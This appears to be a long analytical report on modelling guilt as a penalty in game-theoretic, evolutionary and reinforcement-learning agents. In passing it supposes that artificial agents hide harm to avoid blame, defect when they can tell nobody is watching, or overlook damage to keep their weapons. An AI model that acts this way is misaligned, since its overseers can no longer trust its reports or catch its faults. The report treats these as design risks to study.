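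Kjell and Thompson's own experiment did not find the effect. They asked 95 students to write about guilt, joy or a normal day, and then to play ten rounds for lottery tickets against what the students believed was another person. The other player was a program that cooperated first and then copied the student's previous move. The writing task made no significant difference to total cooperation (F = 0.37), but the students' general preference for fair or selfish outcomes did (F = 9.65, p < 0.005). The first round showed a hint of an effect, but Kjell and Thompson advise caution about it.

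The null result has several possible explanations. With about 32 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The students had no practice rounds and seem to have spent the first five rounds of the game trying things out. Selfish players also had a good reason to cooperate, because ten rounds of cooperation against this program earned 20 tickets and ten rounds of defection earned 12. Kjell and Thompson add that earlier studies may have overstated the effect through publication bias or false positives. Together, the experiments support a modest and often brief effect of guilt, mostly in people who would otherwise behave selfishly.

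### Repair first, self-punishment second

Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg tested self-punishment more directly in 2009. In a study with imagined scenarios, guilty people denied themselves pleasures. In an experiment, people who believed that their poor effort had cost a partner money later imposed financial penalties on themselves. According to Pacific Standard's *I Am Forever in Your Debt*, the researchers reported that self-punishment "did not occur if people had an opportunity for compensating the victim". They called this self-punishment the Dobby effect, after the house-elf in the Harry Potter books who hurts himself when he has done wrong.

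Self-punishment is the fallback in the 2017 model too, but it lowers fitness by as much as an apology does and neither helps the victim, so the model cannot show why people prefer to make amends. A fitness cost represents what people do when they cannot make amends. An engineer who can give an agent the means to repair damage has little reason to start with self-punishment.

Self-punishment also seems to relieve guilt. In a 2011 experiment by Bastian and colleagues, people who recalled shutting somebody out held a hand in painfully cold water for longer, and the pain reduced their guilt. This matches the guilt counter in the 2017 model, which falls each time the agent gives up payoff. But if suffering relieves guilt, it may also weaken the motive to put things right. An agent that punishes itself and then reoffends is following the unrepentant strategy, DGD.

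### What makes people compensate

A 2025 experiment, *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, measured guilt and shame separately in people who could compensate a victim. Each of 42 participants lay in a brain scanner and was one of four "deciders" who estimated numbers of dots. If any decider was wrong, another person supposedly received an electric shock at one of four randomly chosen strengths. The participant then chose how many tokens to give the victim.

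The researchers varied responsibility through the number of other deciders who had also made a mistake, so that a participant who was alone in the error bore the most. (The victim did not exist, the other deciders were working with the researchers, and the results were fixed in advance.) After the game, participants rated the guilt and shame they had felt about different outcomes. The regression coefficients were:

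| | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of harm on the feeling | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Effect of responsibility on the feeling | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Effect of the feeling on compensation | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Harm raised guilt more than shame, and responsibility raised shame more than guilt. Participants reported about as much guilt as shame, and both were associated with larger payments to the victim, but the association was about twice as strong for guilt.

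The researchers also compared eight formulas for how people decide what to pay. In the best one, the participant aims for a payment of roughly

η + κ × H / W

where H is the level of harm, W is the number of people who made the mistake, κ is the person's sensitivity to the harm they share in, and η is a baseline that the person pays regardless. People dislike paying either less or more than this, and the formula has no term for keeping money for themselves. It predicted the exact number of tokens in 31% of decisions, against 9% by chance.

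This is far more specific than a fixed γ, and much of it would be easy to program. An engineer who could measure the harm and count the agents involved could calculate H / W without giving the agent any feelings. A better deduction could therefore include responsibility and harm, which are useful parts of guilt that a simple deduction lacks.

An engineer may not want to copy the formula exactly, because it divides responsibility among everyone involved. Suppose agents each gain 1 point by joining in a harmful act with H = 4, and each then loses H / W, where W is the number of agents involved. An agent acting alone loses 4 points and is better off abstaining. With five agents, each loses only 0.8 points, so the penalty no longer deters any of them. Human guilt may have this weakness in large groups, but a designer of systems with hundreds of agents would not want to reproduce it.

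The experiment is limited as evidence about guilt itself. The researchers controlled harm and responsibility but not participants' feelings, so some of the link between guilt and compensation may come directly from the harm. Participants also rated their feelings only after the game. One of the study's reviewers recommended repeating the work with other tasks. Every wrong in the experiment was an honest mistake, so it matches Rosenstock and O'Connor's agents more closely than DGC.

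### Guilt as letting someone down

Economists have a rival formal account, in which guilt depends on what the other person expected. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg set it out in 2007. In their simplest version, a player A who deals with a player B has the utility

U_A = m_A − θ × max(0, E_B − m_B)

where m_A and m_B are the two players' material payoffs, E_B is the payoff that B expected, and θ is A's sensitivity to guilt. A loses nothing if B gets at least what B expected, and otherwise loses in proportion to B's disappointment. A cannot observe E_B and has to go by a belief about it. This is a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes. Economists call the resulting motive guilt aversion.

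The donation game shows how this differs from a fixed guilt cost. Suppose A thinks that B puts the chance of A's cooperating at q. B then expects qb from A on average, and a defection leaves B short by that amount. Defecting saves A the cost c but brings guilt of θqb, so A cooperates when

θqb > c

With b = 2, c = 1 and θ = 1, A cooperates if q is above one half. With the same conscience, A therefore helps a partner who expects help and defects against one who doesn't, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. The account also explains why promises work, since a promise raises q and makes a later defection feel worse.

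Guilt in this formula lowers A's utility but not A's earnings, so it would not be a loss in a model where agents copy whoever earns most. This may be closer to how guilt feels, but an agent designed this way could reduce its guilt by teaching its partners to expect little. It would also have no defence against a defector who sincerely expected help, because the formula does not include the partner's conduct. Non-social guilt failed in the 2017 model for much the same reason.

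The evidence is mixed. In favour, *Moral emotions and partnership* (2013) reports an experiment in which one partner could take advantage of the other. The researchers used psychological scales to measure how prone people were to guilt and shame. Second-order beliefs, promises and a disposition to guilt all helped predict who behaved generously. The disposition that mattered was a tendency to judge one's own transgressions negatively, which is closer to the judgement of responsibility than to a fear of disappointing someone.

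However, beliefs and generosity could also be correlated because people who already intend to be generous may assume that others expect it of them. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 by asking recipients what they expected and telling the deciders before they chose how much to give. Expectations then had almost no relation to what the deciders gave. Kiryl Khalmetski and colleagues later proposed that some people give more when others expect more, while others enjoy exceeding expectations and give more when others expect less, so the two groups can cancel out in an average. If they are right, guilt aversion describes some people well but is a poor general formula for guilt.

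### Why anyone forgives

Ramsey and Deem think that most evolutionary accounts of guilt focus on the wrong moment, before a person does wrong. Frank and the philosophers Richard Joyce and Scott James mainly emphasise how the dread of guilt keeps people from misbehaving. Ramsey and Deem accept that guilt has this effect but doubt that it explains why guilt evolved. Sympathy, empathy and fear are much older and already restrained people. Guilt seems to have evolved late, requires an understanding of norms and of one's own responsibility, and can damage mental health, so selection would have needed a greater benefit than a little extra restraint to favour it.

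Guilt also leads people to confess, accept punishment and make amends, which puts them at the mercy of others. A group could respond by exploiting them or punishing them severely, which would have made guilt a disadvantage. To explain how guilt evolved, we therefore also need to explain why others forgave.

Their answer is a fairly minimal form of empathy. Seeing someone in distress is distressing, and people try to end their own discomfort, often by easing the other person's. Empathy is also associated with less anger and aggression. If early humans had this response before guilt evolved, a wrongdoer who was visibly suffering from guilt would have been punished less and had a better chance of rejoining the group. Wanting to relieve their own discomfort would have been enough to make observers lenient, even if they weren't kind. Ramsey and Deem support the claim that empathy came first with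 evidence that simple forms of it occur in many animals, whereas guilt may be unique to humans.

Fakers are a problem for this account too, particularly because guilt has no distinctive facial expression or posture. Ramsey and Deem argue that people can instead signal guilt through actions that demand a sacrifice, such as confessing, submitting to punishment and repairing the damage. A person who feels guilty is more likely to go through with these than one who is calculating. Members of small groups also remember and gossip, so a faker would not succeed for long. In modern courts, remorse can both hurt and help a defendant. It makes a conviction more likely, because people read it as a sign of responsibility, but it tends to bring a lighter sentence.

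The payoff models don't explain what would keep the cost of guilt low enough for sincere agents to bear. Ramsey and Deem propose empathy as an explanation. It could keep the cost down by limiting how harshly others treat someone who apologises.

The idea that empathy in others lowers the cost of guilt only partly fits the 2017 model, where γ is a loss that the agent inflicts on itself. Empathy in others would not obviously reduce that loss. It restrains revenge, severe punishment and exile, which the model leaves out. The idea fits Rosenstock and O'Connor's model better, because there the cost of an apology can include reparations that the partner demands, and partners may demand less from someone whose guilt looks real.

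The account gives discomfort a role that lost payoff cannot fill. Observers already respond to distress, and forgiveness follows from that response. In the payoff models, forgiveness needs no explanation because the modeller has written it into the strategy. An engineer can do the same for a group of artificial agents, which then do not need empathy. The people who deal with those agents cannot be programmed this way, however, and they might respond to a machine that seemed distressed much as they respond to a person, whether or not the machine felt anything. Guilt would then be easy to fake convincingly.

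### Guilt or shame, nature or culture

Kurth (2023), in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, agrees that a good theory must explain guilt after the act, but argues that Ramsey and Deem may have explained shame instead. Their description of guilt relies on the traditional view that guilt leads to amends and shame to hiding. Much of the evidence for that view comes from one questionnaire, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect. Its questions about guilt tend to mention taking responsibility and making amends, while those about shame tend to mention avoidance. People who score high on "guilt" therefore look helpful partly because of how the test defines guilt. Studies that use other methods find much more overlap between the two emotions, and some find that shame is the more helpful one.

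The courtroom evidence has a similar weakness. Mock jurors read about defendants who said they felt remorse, apologised, cried, or looked down and spoke in a trembling voice. Downcast eyes and crying fit shame at least as well as guilt, since only shame has a recognisable bodily expression.

In a second objection, Kurth accepts for the sake of argument that guilt and shame are distinct. Shame probably evolved from the submissive displays weaker animals use to avoid attack, and it seems to have appeared after empathy but before guilt. Empathy would then have helped ashamed people rejoin the group before guilt existed. If shame already served this purpose, it is unclear why selection would have produced another complicated and painful emotion to do nearly the same thing.

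Kurth suggests that culture produced guilt instead. In small communities, gossip and scolding could control occasional offenders. These methods worked less well as societies grew, and a learned habit of acknowledging and repairing harm would have helped to compensate. Shame had already made people inclined to take back those who made amends. As evidence, Kurth notes that guilt has no characteristic expression and no clear precursor in other primates, that some small-scale cultures have no word for it, and that its pattern of brain activity appears to vary between cultures.

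The first part of this reply, that guilt and shame overlap, is stronger than the second. The story about growing societies is as speculative as the one it replaces, and a missing word is weak evidence that a feeling is missing. The overlap appears in the experiments described above. In Kjell and Thompson's study, participants who wrote about guilt scored higher on both guilt and shame than those who wrote about joy, and the researchers concluded that guilt may be difficult to induce alone. The 2025 experiment separated the two only by degree, since harm and responsibility raised both feelings, and both feelings predicted compensation.

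That experiment also included a questionnaire open to Kurth's criticism. One of its measures of guilt-proneness was a tendency to take reparative action, which unsurprisingly correlated with paying compensation (r = 0.33). However, a measure of how badly people judged their own behaviour had a slightly stronger correlation (r = 0.39), and the criticism applies less to that measure.

A cultural origin for guilt would not be much of a problem for the payoff models. Rosenstock and O'Connor state that their conditions apply whether people inherit guilt or learn it, and in the 2025 simulations agents copy successful neighbours, which resembles social learning at least as much as inheritance. Shame is a more serious problem, because a deduction of γ does not specify what the feeling is about. The sequence "defect, lose points, then cooperate" describes an ashamed agent as well as a guilty one,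 and also an agent that paid a fine and learned from it.

What triggers the penalty matters to a designer, who may not care whether it is called guilt or shame. According to the functional theories that *Human neurocomputational mechanisms* set out to test, guilt responds to harm done to others, while shame responds to the danger of losing their good opinion. An agent penalised for being blamed can escape the penalty by hiding the harm, which would not help an agent penalised for the harm itself. Hiding and evasion are among the behaviours that psychologists associate with shame. A model that represents the penalty as a single number cannot distinguish these agents, even though only one of them has a reason to cover up its mistakes.

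### The case against building the feeling

Most of the parts of guilt that change behaviour, including assessing harm and responsibility and trying to repair the damage, do not obviously require an agent to feel anything. If an engineer could build felt guilt, there would be a moral reason not to. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a worldwide moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His concern was that a conscious machine might suffer, and that people could copy it in enormous numbers before anyone understood what they had done. His argument concerns suffering in general, but guilt is a clear case because it is unpleasant by nature. The clinical studies that Ramsey and Deem cite suggest how severe it can become in humans. The objection applies only to a machine with experiences, not to a deduction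 in a simulation or a penalty that no one feels, and it would be stronger the more closely the machine's guilt matched the human kind.

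## What guilt adds to a fixed penalty or an outside sanction

In a single round of the donation game, a designer can secure cooperation with a single fixed penalty for defecting. Whatever its partner does, an agent that defects saves c, the amount it would give up by donating, so any penalty above c makes cooperation the better move.

The guilt cost γ has the same minimum in the 2017 model. To this extent, guilt works by lowering the payoff from defection, which a fixed penalty does more directly.

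The model's maximum guilt cost, 9 in the ten-round example, doesn't apply when a designer sets every agent's reward. The maximum exists because guilt-prone agents compete with defectors that incur no guilt cost, and the designer has no such defectors to worry about. In this game, penalties of 1.1 and 50 lead to the same choice, and an agent that always cooperates incurs neither. That agent earns 1 per round with its own kind, compared with 0.79 for the repairing strategy, DGC, at a guilt cost of 1.1.

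Outside this simple game, a very large penalty could do harm, for instance by making a learner avoid any situation where it might defect by accident. In Singh and colleagues' grid world, the thirst penalty worked well only within a narrow range.

If another designer's agents always defect, an agent under a blanket penalty also keeps cooperating with them and loses 1 point in every round. Non-social guilt has the same weakness, and the remedy is similar. The designer can penalise defection only in the first round and after rounds in which the partner cooperated. An agent that considers just the current round will then cooperate first and afterwards copy its partner's last move. It never incurs the penalty, and it doesn't have to display guilt or detect it in others.

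An outside sanction has to pass the same threshold, adjusted for the chance of detection. If enforcers catch half of all defections, each sanction has to exceed 2c. Even then, it deters only agents that can't tell when they are being watched, because an agent that can tell will defect when it is unobserved.

### Reciprocity without guilt

The 2017 model has no strategy like tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Pereira and colleagues set out to find when guilt improves cooperation compared with "the case when guilt is absent", but without guilt their model contains only agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect, and the defectors win easily. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* and the 2025 paper also lack a strategy like tit-for-tat. The improvement might therefore come simply from refusing to cooperate with defectors, which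 any reciprocator does.

We calculated the figures below for this report, using the published payoffs (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1) and ten rounds. Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses 1 point in the first round and nothing afterwards. The table shows averages per round, with social DGC at a guilt cost of 1.1 for comparison.

| | With its own kind | Against a defector | Defector's payoff against it |
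|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Social DGC | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |

Two defectors earn 0 from each other, so tit-for-tat risk-dominates defection even without a guilt cost, because 1 − 0.1 is greater than 0.2 + 0. In the donation game generally, this holds when the number of rounds, Ω, is greater than (b + c)/(b − c), which is three with these payoffs.

Risk dominance compares only two strategies at a time, but the calculation can be extended to a population of 100 agents that copy one another as in that model. With cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat, the population spends about 72% of its time at tit-for-tat, and about 73% of all moves are cooperative. With the two guilty defecting strategies in place of tit-for-tat, it spends about 80% of its time at DGC, and about 74% of moves are cooperative. (The published figures for DGC, 67% and 64%, are lower because that model also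 includes CGC, a duplicate of the unconditional cooperator that gives the population a second way to drift away from DGC.)

Guilt does better at taking over a population of defectors. A lone DGC agent succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with just under 3% for a lone tit-for-tat agent, because tit-for-tat lets each defector exploit it once. But the two end up with almost the same amount of cooperation, and the average payoff is higher with tit-for-tat, at about 0.73 compared with 0.65. The guilt results are also close to the best possible, since they use a guilt cost of 1.1, which is near the ideal value for a parameter that tit-for-tat doesn't need.

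Tit-for-tat is not a good rule for every system. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat agents take turns exploiting each other and average 0.5 from then on. In *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) add that this kind of reciprocity quickly collapses in groups, where a member who withholds help from one free rider also withholds it from everyone else.

Guilt can add more in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, which includes both mistakes and grim trigger, a strategy that reciprocates without guilt. The models therefore give better evidence that guilt helps agents recover from errors than that it helps them resist defectors.

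### Guilt as a secret handshake

Rosenstock and O'Connor compare their guilt-prone strategy to a "secret handshake", a private signal that agents use to decide whom to trust. They also mention "green beards", biologists' term for traits that may be unrelated to altruism but help carriers recognize and help one another.

The comparison fits DGC even better. Each DGC agent takes the other's payment of γ as a sign that it can start cooperating, so guilt in this model works as a costly signal of conditional cooperation. Every payoff would have been the same if the modellers had described the payment as burning money after the first move.

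This reading also explains why guilt needs a minimum cost. DGD, the unrepentant strategy, has the badge but keeps defecting, so the badge must cost more than an agent can gain by misusing it.

Engineers can use digital signatures, which take their rightful owners almost no effort to produce and are very hard to forge. This is close to the best case in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, where apologising reduces a faker's payoff more than a sincere agent's. But a signature proves who issued a credential, not how its holder will behave, so somebody still has to check the agents before vouching for them and withdraw the credential from any that defect. A payment made during the interaction works without a common authority, so it could be useful between strangers in a system where nobody is in charge.

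### Whether a rule could do the same work

Guilt needs no outside monitor, since the agent knows what it did. A penalty in the agent's own reward has the same advantage if the software can recognise the act. That is easy in a game where defection is one of two possible moves, but much harder when the wrong is a misleading answer or a fault passed on to another agent. Guilt doesn't solve this problem, because an agent has to notice the harm before it can feel guilty about it.

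Self-punishment, like a fixed penalty, also works without agents who are willing to punish others. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual worry that second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the punishing to others, do better than the punishers, though it concludes that modest punishment can still recruit a lot of cooperation. Language-model agents may also leave the punishing to others. In *Internal vs. External*, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another, but none of the 30 deliberating groups proposed a rule that told agents to do so. Every penalty they wrote depended on the simulation or an overseer to carry it out.

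A penalty can depend on context, as human guilt does, if the designer supplies the relevant facts, such as the partner's conduct, the size of the harm and the agent's share in it. But it is hard to anticipate which facts will matter. A human conscience can respond to a situation that nobody has written a rule for, and this may be its most important advantage over a fixed penalty. The guilt models don't represent this ability, because their agents respond only to two moves and a payment, all of which the modeller specified in advance.

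A rule can also restore cooperation after an error, though this looks like a stronger case for guilt. Under "contrite" tit-for-tat, the usual example, an agent that has defected by mistake cooperates in the next round and doesn't retaliate when its partner defects in return. With the payoffs above, the offender earns 2 and then −1, and the victim earns −1 and then 2. Each has lost 1 point compared with two rounds of cooperation, and they then go back to cooperating. The offender's loss in the second round benefits the victim, whereas a loss from guilt benefits nobody. The rule requires both agents to agree on who made the mistake. An apology could help with that, but a plain message would be enough between agents that can trust each other's reports.

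Guilt's role in showing intent to strangers is harder to replace. Partners learn nothing from a penalty hidden in an agent's reward. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* similarly argues that people's inner motives are not visible, so signals of them must involve a loss to be reliable. A company could publish an agent's objective or let an auditor inspect it, but partners would have to believe that the published version was the one in use. Where they can't check, a visible sacrifice may be worthwhile. It must be a real loss to the agent or its owner, but it doesn't have to be guilt.

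### Inner costs alongside outside sanctions

A designer can also combine an inner cost with a sanction, and the best theoretical support for this comes from models of norm internalisation. A person has internalised a norm when they follow it as an end in itself and not just to avoid trouble. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated individuals who could join in collective action and punish free riders. Each individual tried to maximise a utility function that initially gave norms no weight. If the ability to internalise norms evolved, that weight increased.

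Internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, but it evolved much more easily and affected behaviour much more when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting participation alone was not effective. Intermediate levels of internalisation were the most common, though some populations included a few individuals who would make extreme sacrifices for the group and others who were immune to its norms. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, which presents a later set of models, also finds that norms have to encourage punishment sufficiently, relative to cooperation.

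Odouard and colleagues give a reason why internalisation and punishment might work well together. Punishing is a heavy burden when defectors are common and a light one when they are rare. The internalisation they study has the opposite pattern, because internalisers follow the majority and take on the burden of cooperating only once most of the group cooperates. An internal penalty can also apply to acts that nobody sees. Gavrilets and Richerson had assumed that punishers could reach every defector, so Odouard and colleagues built a model in which half of all actions go unobserved.

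In each round, every agent in that model learns its own chance p of being observed, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Agents seen defecting lose their share b̄ of what the group has produced. An agent cooperates, apart from occasional errors, when

p × b̄ ≥ (1 − w)c

where w is the strength of its inner commitment. An agent with w = 0 simply weighs the expected loss against the cost of cooperating. If b̄ is 3.5 times c, it defects whenever p is below about 0.29. With w = 0.5 the limit falls to about 0.14, and with w = 1 the agent cooperates even when nobody can see it.

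Moving a term across the inequality gives p × b̄ + wc ≥ c, so the inner commitment has the same effect on the agent's choice as a fixed penalty of wc for defecting, added to the expected sanction. It lowers the agent's fitness only through the cost of cooperating. In this respect it is more like the penalties engineers write than like the guilt cost γ.

Internalisers began as 2% of the population, and unconditional cooperators replaced them in the comparison runs. When the benefit of cooperating was in a middle range, about 3 to 3.5 times its cost, the runs with internalisers had significantly more cooperation, and in most of these conditions cooperation above the error rate at least doubled. At higher or lower benefits, internalisers made no significant difference. They were most effective when they averaged only about 10% of the population, and most of the increase in cooperation came from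 other agents.

The internalisers mainly pushed groups to extremes. They joined the majority in cooperative groups and helped to keep cooperation high, but they lowered it further in uncooperative groups. In the version of the model with groups spread over a landscape, they also helped populations escape from long slumps. Without internalisers, slumps of more than 3,000 rounds made up 33% of all the time spent in slumps, compared with 3% when internalisers were present. This effect was much weaker in the simpler version.

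An engineer might conclude that only some agents need an inner cost, at least where sanctions already do part of the work. Copying the human mechanism would be riskier, because agents that absorb the majority's norm can absorb a bad one. The equations in *Modelling social norms*, a review, show how this could happen. In one model it describes, by Gavrilets, people lose utility when they depart from their own standard, from what their peers expect or do, or from the demands of an authority. Leaving out the peers and simplifying the notation, the utility of making an effort x is

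u = payoff − ½A(x − y)² − ½B(x − z)²

where y is the person's own standard, z is what the authority demands, and A and B are the weights on each. Suppose that each unit of effort costs c and that y and z are both 1. The best choice is then x = 1 − c/(A + B). Only the sum of the weights matters, so the designer could double the inner cost or add an equal outside one and get the same behaviour.

Guilt can weaken over time, unlike a fixed penalty. In Gavrilets's model, a person's own standard moves towards what they have been doing, what others in the group do and what the authority wants, so someone who cuts corners among people who cut corners gradually stops minding. A fixed penalty's stability is an advantage as long as the designer has chosen the right norm.

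Guilt can also motivate the people who enforce a norm. Dutta, Levine and Modica (2021), in *The whip and the Bible*, model a group in which some members, called acolytes, lose utility h if they neglect their duty. (The letters here differ from the paper's.) They write that this loss "can be interpreted as guilt for violating the social norm". The other members are opportunists, who feel no such loss. Each member should produce a certain quota for the group, and a monitor receives a signal of whether they did. The signal is always bad if the member shirked, but it is also bad with probability e if the member met the quota. If the monitor reports a bad signal, the group imposes a punishment P on the member, and the monitor loses mP as a result.

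An opportunist never reports anyone, because reporting costs something and brings no benefit. An acolyte reports as long as mP is no more than h. If a is the share of acolytes, a selfish producer will meet a quota of up to a(1 − e)P. The largest quota that opportunists will meet is therefore

a(1 − e)h/m

Suppose half the members are acolytes, h is 1, e is 0.1 and m is 0.2. Punishments can then be as large as 5, and even the opportunists will produce 2.25 units each. If the group relied on conscience alone, acolytes would produce up to 1 unit each and opportunists nothing, for an average of at most 0.5. A modest inner penalty can therefore have a much larger effect when it motivates honest reporting than when it only motivates production.

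Sanctions have their own cost because honest producers are sometimes punished by mistake. With the same numbers, these errors add about 0.13 to the cost of every unit that opportunists produce. Conscience avoids this cost because acolytes know whether they did their duty. But it is less flexible, since Dutta and colleagues assume that a group can fit punishments to each situation but cannot instil a norm case by case. That assumption is about people, and a programmer could easily design agents for which it doesn't hold.

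These results support combining sanctions with an internal penalty, and especially giving monitors a reason to report honestly. They do not show that guilt works better than a fixed penalty, because both models represent the internal penalty as a term in the agent's decision. If the designer also builds the monitors, a penalty for failing to report would serve the same purpose as the acolytes.

### Taking options away

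In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) gave an armed robot a guilt score. As the score rises, the robot loses its weapons in stages, starting with the most destructive. Guilt here is neither a payoff cost nor a sanction in the usual sense. Arkin says the aim is to make a harmful event less likely to recur.

The score rises when operators criticise the robot or when it finds that an attack did more damage than it had predicted. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, work through a simulated mission. The robot bombs an enemy unit, expecting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find that two noncombatants have died, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The adaptor computes

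0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each death counts 1, underestimating the casualties by one step counts 50, and underestimating the structural damage by one step counts 25. The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. The resulting score is high enough to disable the robot's guided bombs, so it uses missiles on its next target. More noncombatants die than the robot predicted, the score reaches the maximum of 100, and every weapon shuts down, though the robot can still carry out reconnaissance. The score never falls during a mission, and the weapons stay off until a review afterwards, unless an operator overrides the restriction and accepts responsibility.

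Arkin and colleagues state that the robot doesn't feel guilt and that they chose the numbers arbitrarily, to demonstrate the idea. The adaptor works like penalty points on a driving licence. Failures add up, so several small ones can lead to the same restriction as one large one. The adaptor also doesn't have to make the robot want anything, which avoids the problem that AI agents may not care about fines or imprisonment.

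It is strange that, with the example weights, most of the 57.75 points come from the robot's misjudgement and hardly any from the deaths. If it had predicted both deaths and judged them acceptable for the mission, they would have added at most 1.5 points. The scaling for importance is also questionable, because the same damage would add 77 points on a mission of low importance but 38.5 on one of high importance. The robot could therefore cause that damage twice before losing all its weapons on low-importance missions, and three times on high-importance ones.

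*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, raises the more basic objection that such a system acts only after an atrocity. This is true of the adaptor, but Arkin and colleagues pair it with an "ethical governor", which checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and blocks those that break them. In one test, it stopped a drone from firing on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. The governor uses fixed rules to prevent unlawful attacks, and the adaptor limits the damage when those rules, or the estimates behind them, turn out to be wrong.

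The adaptor leaves out much of what makes guilt useful between people. It doesn't make amends to anyone, and Arkin and colleagues had not yet built the part that would turn a review into new rules. It also still relies on outside monitoring, since in the example other people discovered the deaths. If a designer combined it with a learner that earned reward for completing missions, the learner would have an incentive to overlook damage to keep its weapons.

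Restriction also works better for some acts than for others. A robot that loses its bombs becomes less dangerous to bystanders and can still do other work. In the donation game, an agent that lost the ability to defect would have no protection against partners that always defect.

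## Experiments with reinforcement learners given guilt or penalty terms

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test of guilt than evolutionary models do, because the guilty agent doesn't have to outcompete guiltless rivals. A designer can add a guilt term to an agent's reward, a technique called reward shaping, and see whether the agent learns to cooperate. The natural control would be a second agent trained in the same game with a fixed penalty that reduces its reward by the same average amount.

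None of the experiments below includes that control. Most date from 2018 to 2023, and they cover learners given guilt, fixed moral rewards, a dislike of inequality, or external sanctions. Work from 2026 has extended some of them and exposed weaknesses in others, and one experiment from that year comes fairly close to including the control.

### A learner that avoids letting its partner down

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner around Battigalli and Dufwenberg's idea that guilt depends on what the other person expected. They tested it in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In one test the payoffs to the row player were:

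| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | R = 40 | S = 0 |
| Hunt hare | T = 30 | P = 20 |

The letters have the same meanings as in the prisoner's dilemma, but R is now larger than T. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both Nash equilibria. The first is better for both players, but the second is safer. A selfish player should hunt stag only if it thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

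After each round, the guilt-averse learner goes through four steps:

1. It observes whether each player hunted stag or hare.
2. It updates two beliefs. One is p, the probability that its partner hunts stag. The other is q, the probability that its partner expects the learner to hunt stag.
3. It estimates the payoff that its partner expected, φ = pqR + p(1−q)S + (1−p)qT + (1−p)(1−q)P.
4. It subtracts θ × max(0, φ − the partner's actual payoff) from its own reward, where θ is its sensitivity to guilt, and learns from the result.

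To update p, the learner also predicts what a selfish partner would do, and it relies on this prediction more when similar predictions have been right.

Suppose p and q are both one half, so the partner expects 22.5. If both players hunt hare, the partner gets 20, and the learner loses 2.5θ for the shortfall. This guilt penalty doesn't depend on who caused the shortfall, so the learner can be penalized even when its partner caused it.

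Guilt can remove the hare-hunting equilibrium because a player that switches to stag alone does its partner a favour. The player's own payoff falls from P to S, but the partner's rises from P to T. The switch is worthwhile when

S − θ max(0, φ − T) > P − θ max(0, φ − P)

If φ is between P and T, the left side contains no guilt, and the condition becomes θ > (P − S)/(φ − P). If φ is above T, the condition is θ > (P − S)/(T − P). Hunting stag together remains an equilibrium in both cases, because nobody can expect more than R, so it disappoints nobody. When the condition on θ holds, hunting stag together is the only equilibrium in which players don't randomise.

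With the payoffs above, θ must exceed 8 when the partner expects 22.5, and 2 when the partner expects 30 or more. If the partner expects 20 or less, two hare hunters don't disappoint each other, so hare hunting remains an equilibrium however sensitive to guilt they are. When p and q are equal, the partner expects 20 or less if both are at most one third. The proof therefore requires agents that already expect a fair amount of cooperation.

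In the test with these payoffs, Nguyen and colleagues set θ at 200. If a learner hunted hare while its partner went for stag, and the partner expected 22.5 but got nothing, the learner would lose 4,500 points in a game where the best payoff is 40. Guilt on this scale is close to a ban on hunting hare. The penalty also applies when the partner expects less than 20 but still goes for stag, so it can have an effect even where the proof does not apply.

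After 500 steps, guilt-averse agents that updated their beliefs about their partner's expectations cooperated more than those that did not. The difference was largest when both agents started out unlikely to cooperate.

In the next experiment, learners played the game on a four-by-four grid with a moving stag and stationary hares. Selfish learners did not learn to cooperate whether they started near the stag or the hares. When they started near the stag, guilt-averse learners did about as well as "inequity-averse" ones, which lose reward when payoffs are unequal. When they started near the hares, both kinds of guilt-averse learner learned faster than the inequity-averse ones, and the kind that updated its beliefs about expectations was the fastest. The result shows that guilt can work in this game. But learning speed depends on a penalty's size as well as its trigger, so showing that guilt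 is the better trigger would require penalties of matched size.

The last tests used a simulated island where agents could collect treasures worth 10 on their own or cooperate to kill a beast worth 300. Adding guilt and belief modelling to an existing exploration method made agents attack the beast together sooner. The tests compared this combination only with the exploration method by itself, so they can't show whether the effect came from guilt or from modelling the partner, or whether another incentive to fight together would have had the same effect.

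### Why the stag hunt is an easier test

In a stag hunt, a selfish player wants to cooperate with a cooperator. Guilt has to overcome distrust, but once both players hunt stag, self-interest keeps them cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt has to overcome the temptation to defect for as long as the game lasts.

The formula could do this between two guilt-averse agents. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1), a partner who expects mutual cooperation expects a payoff of 1. If the learner defects, the partner gets −1 and the learner receives a guilt penalty of 2θ. This penalty outweighs the extra point from defecting if θ is above 0.5.

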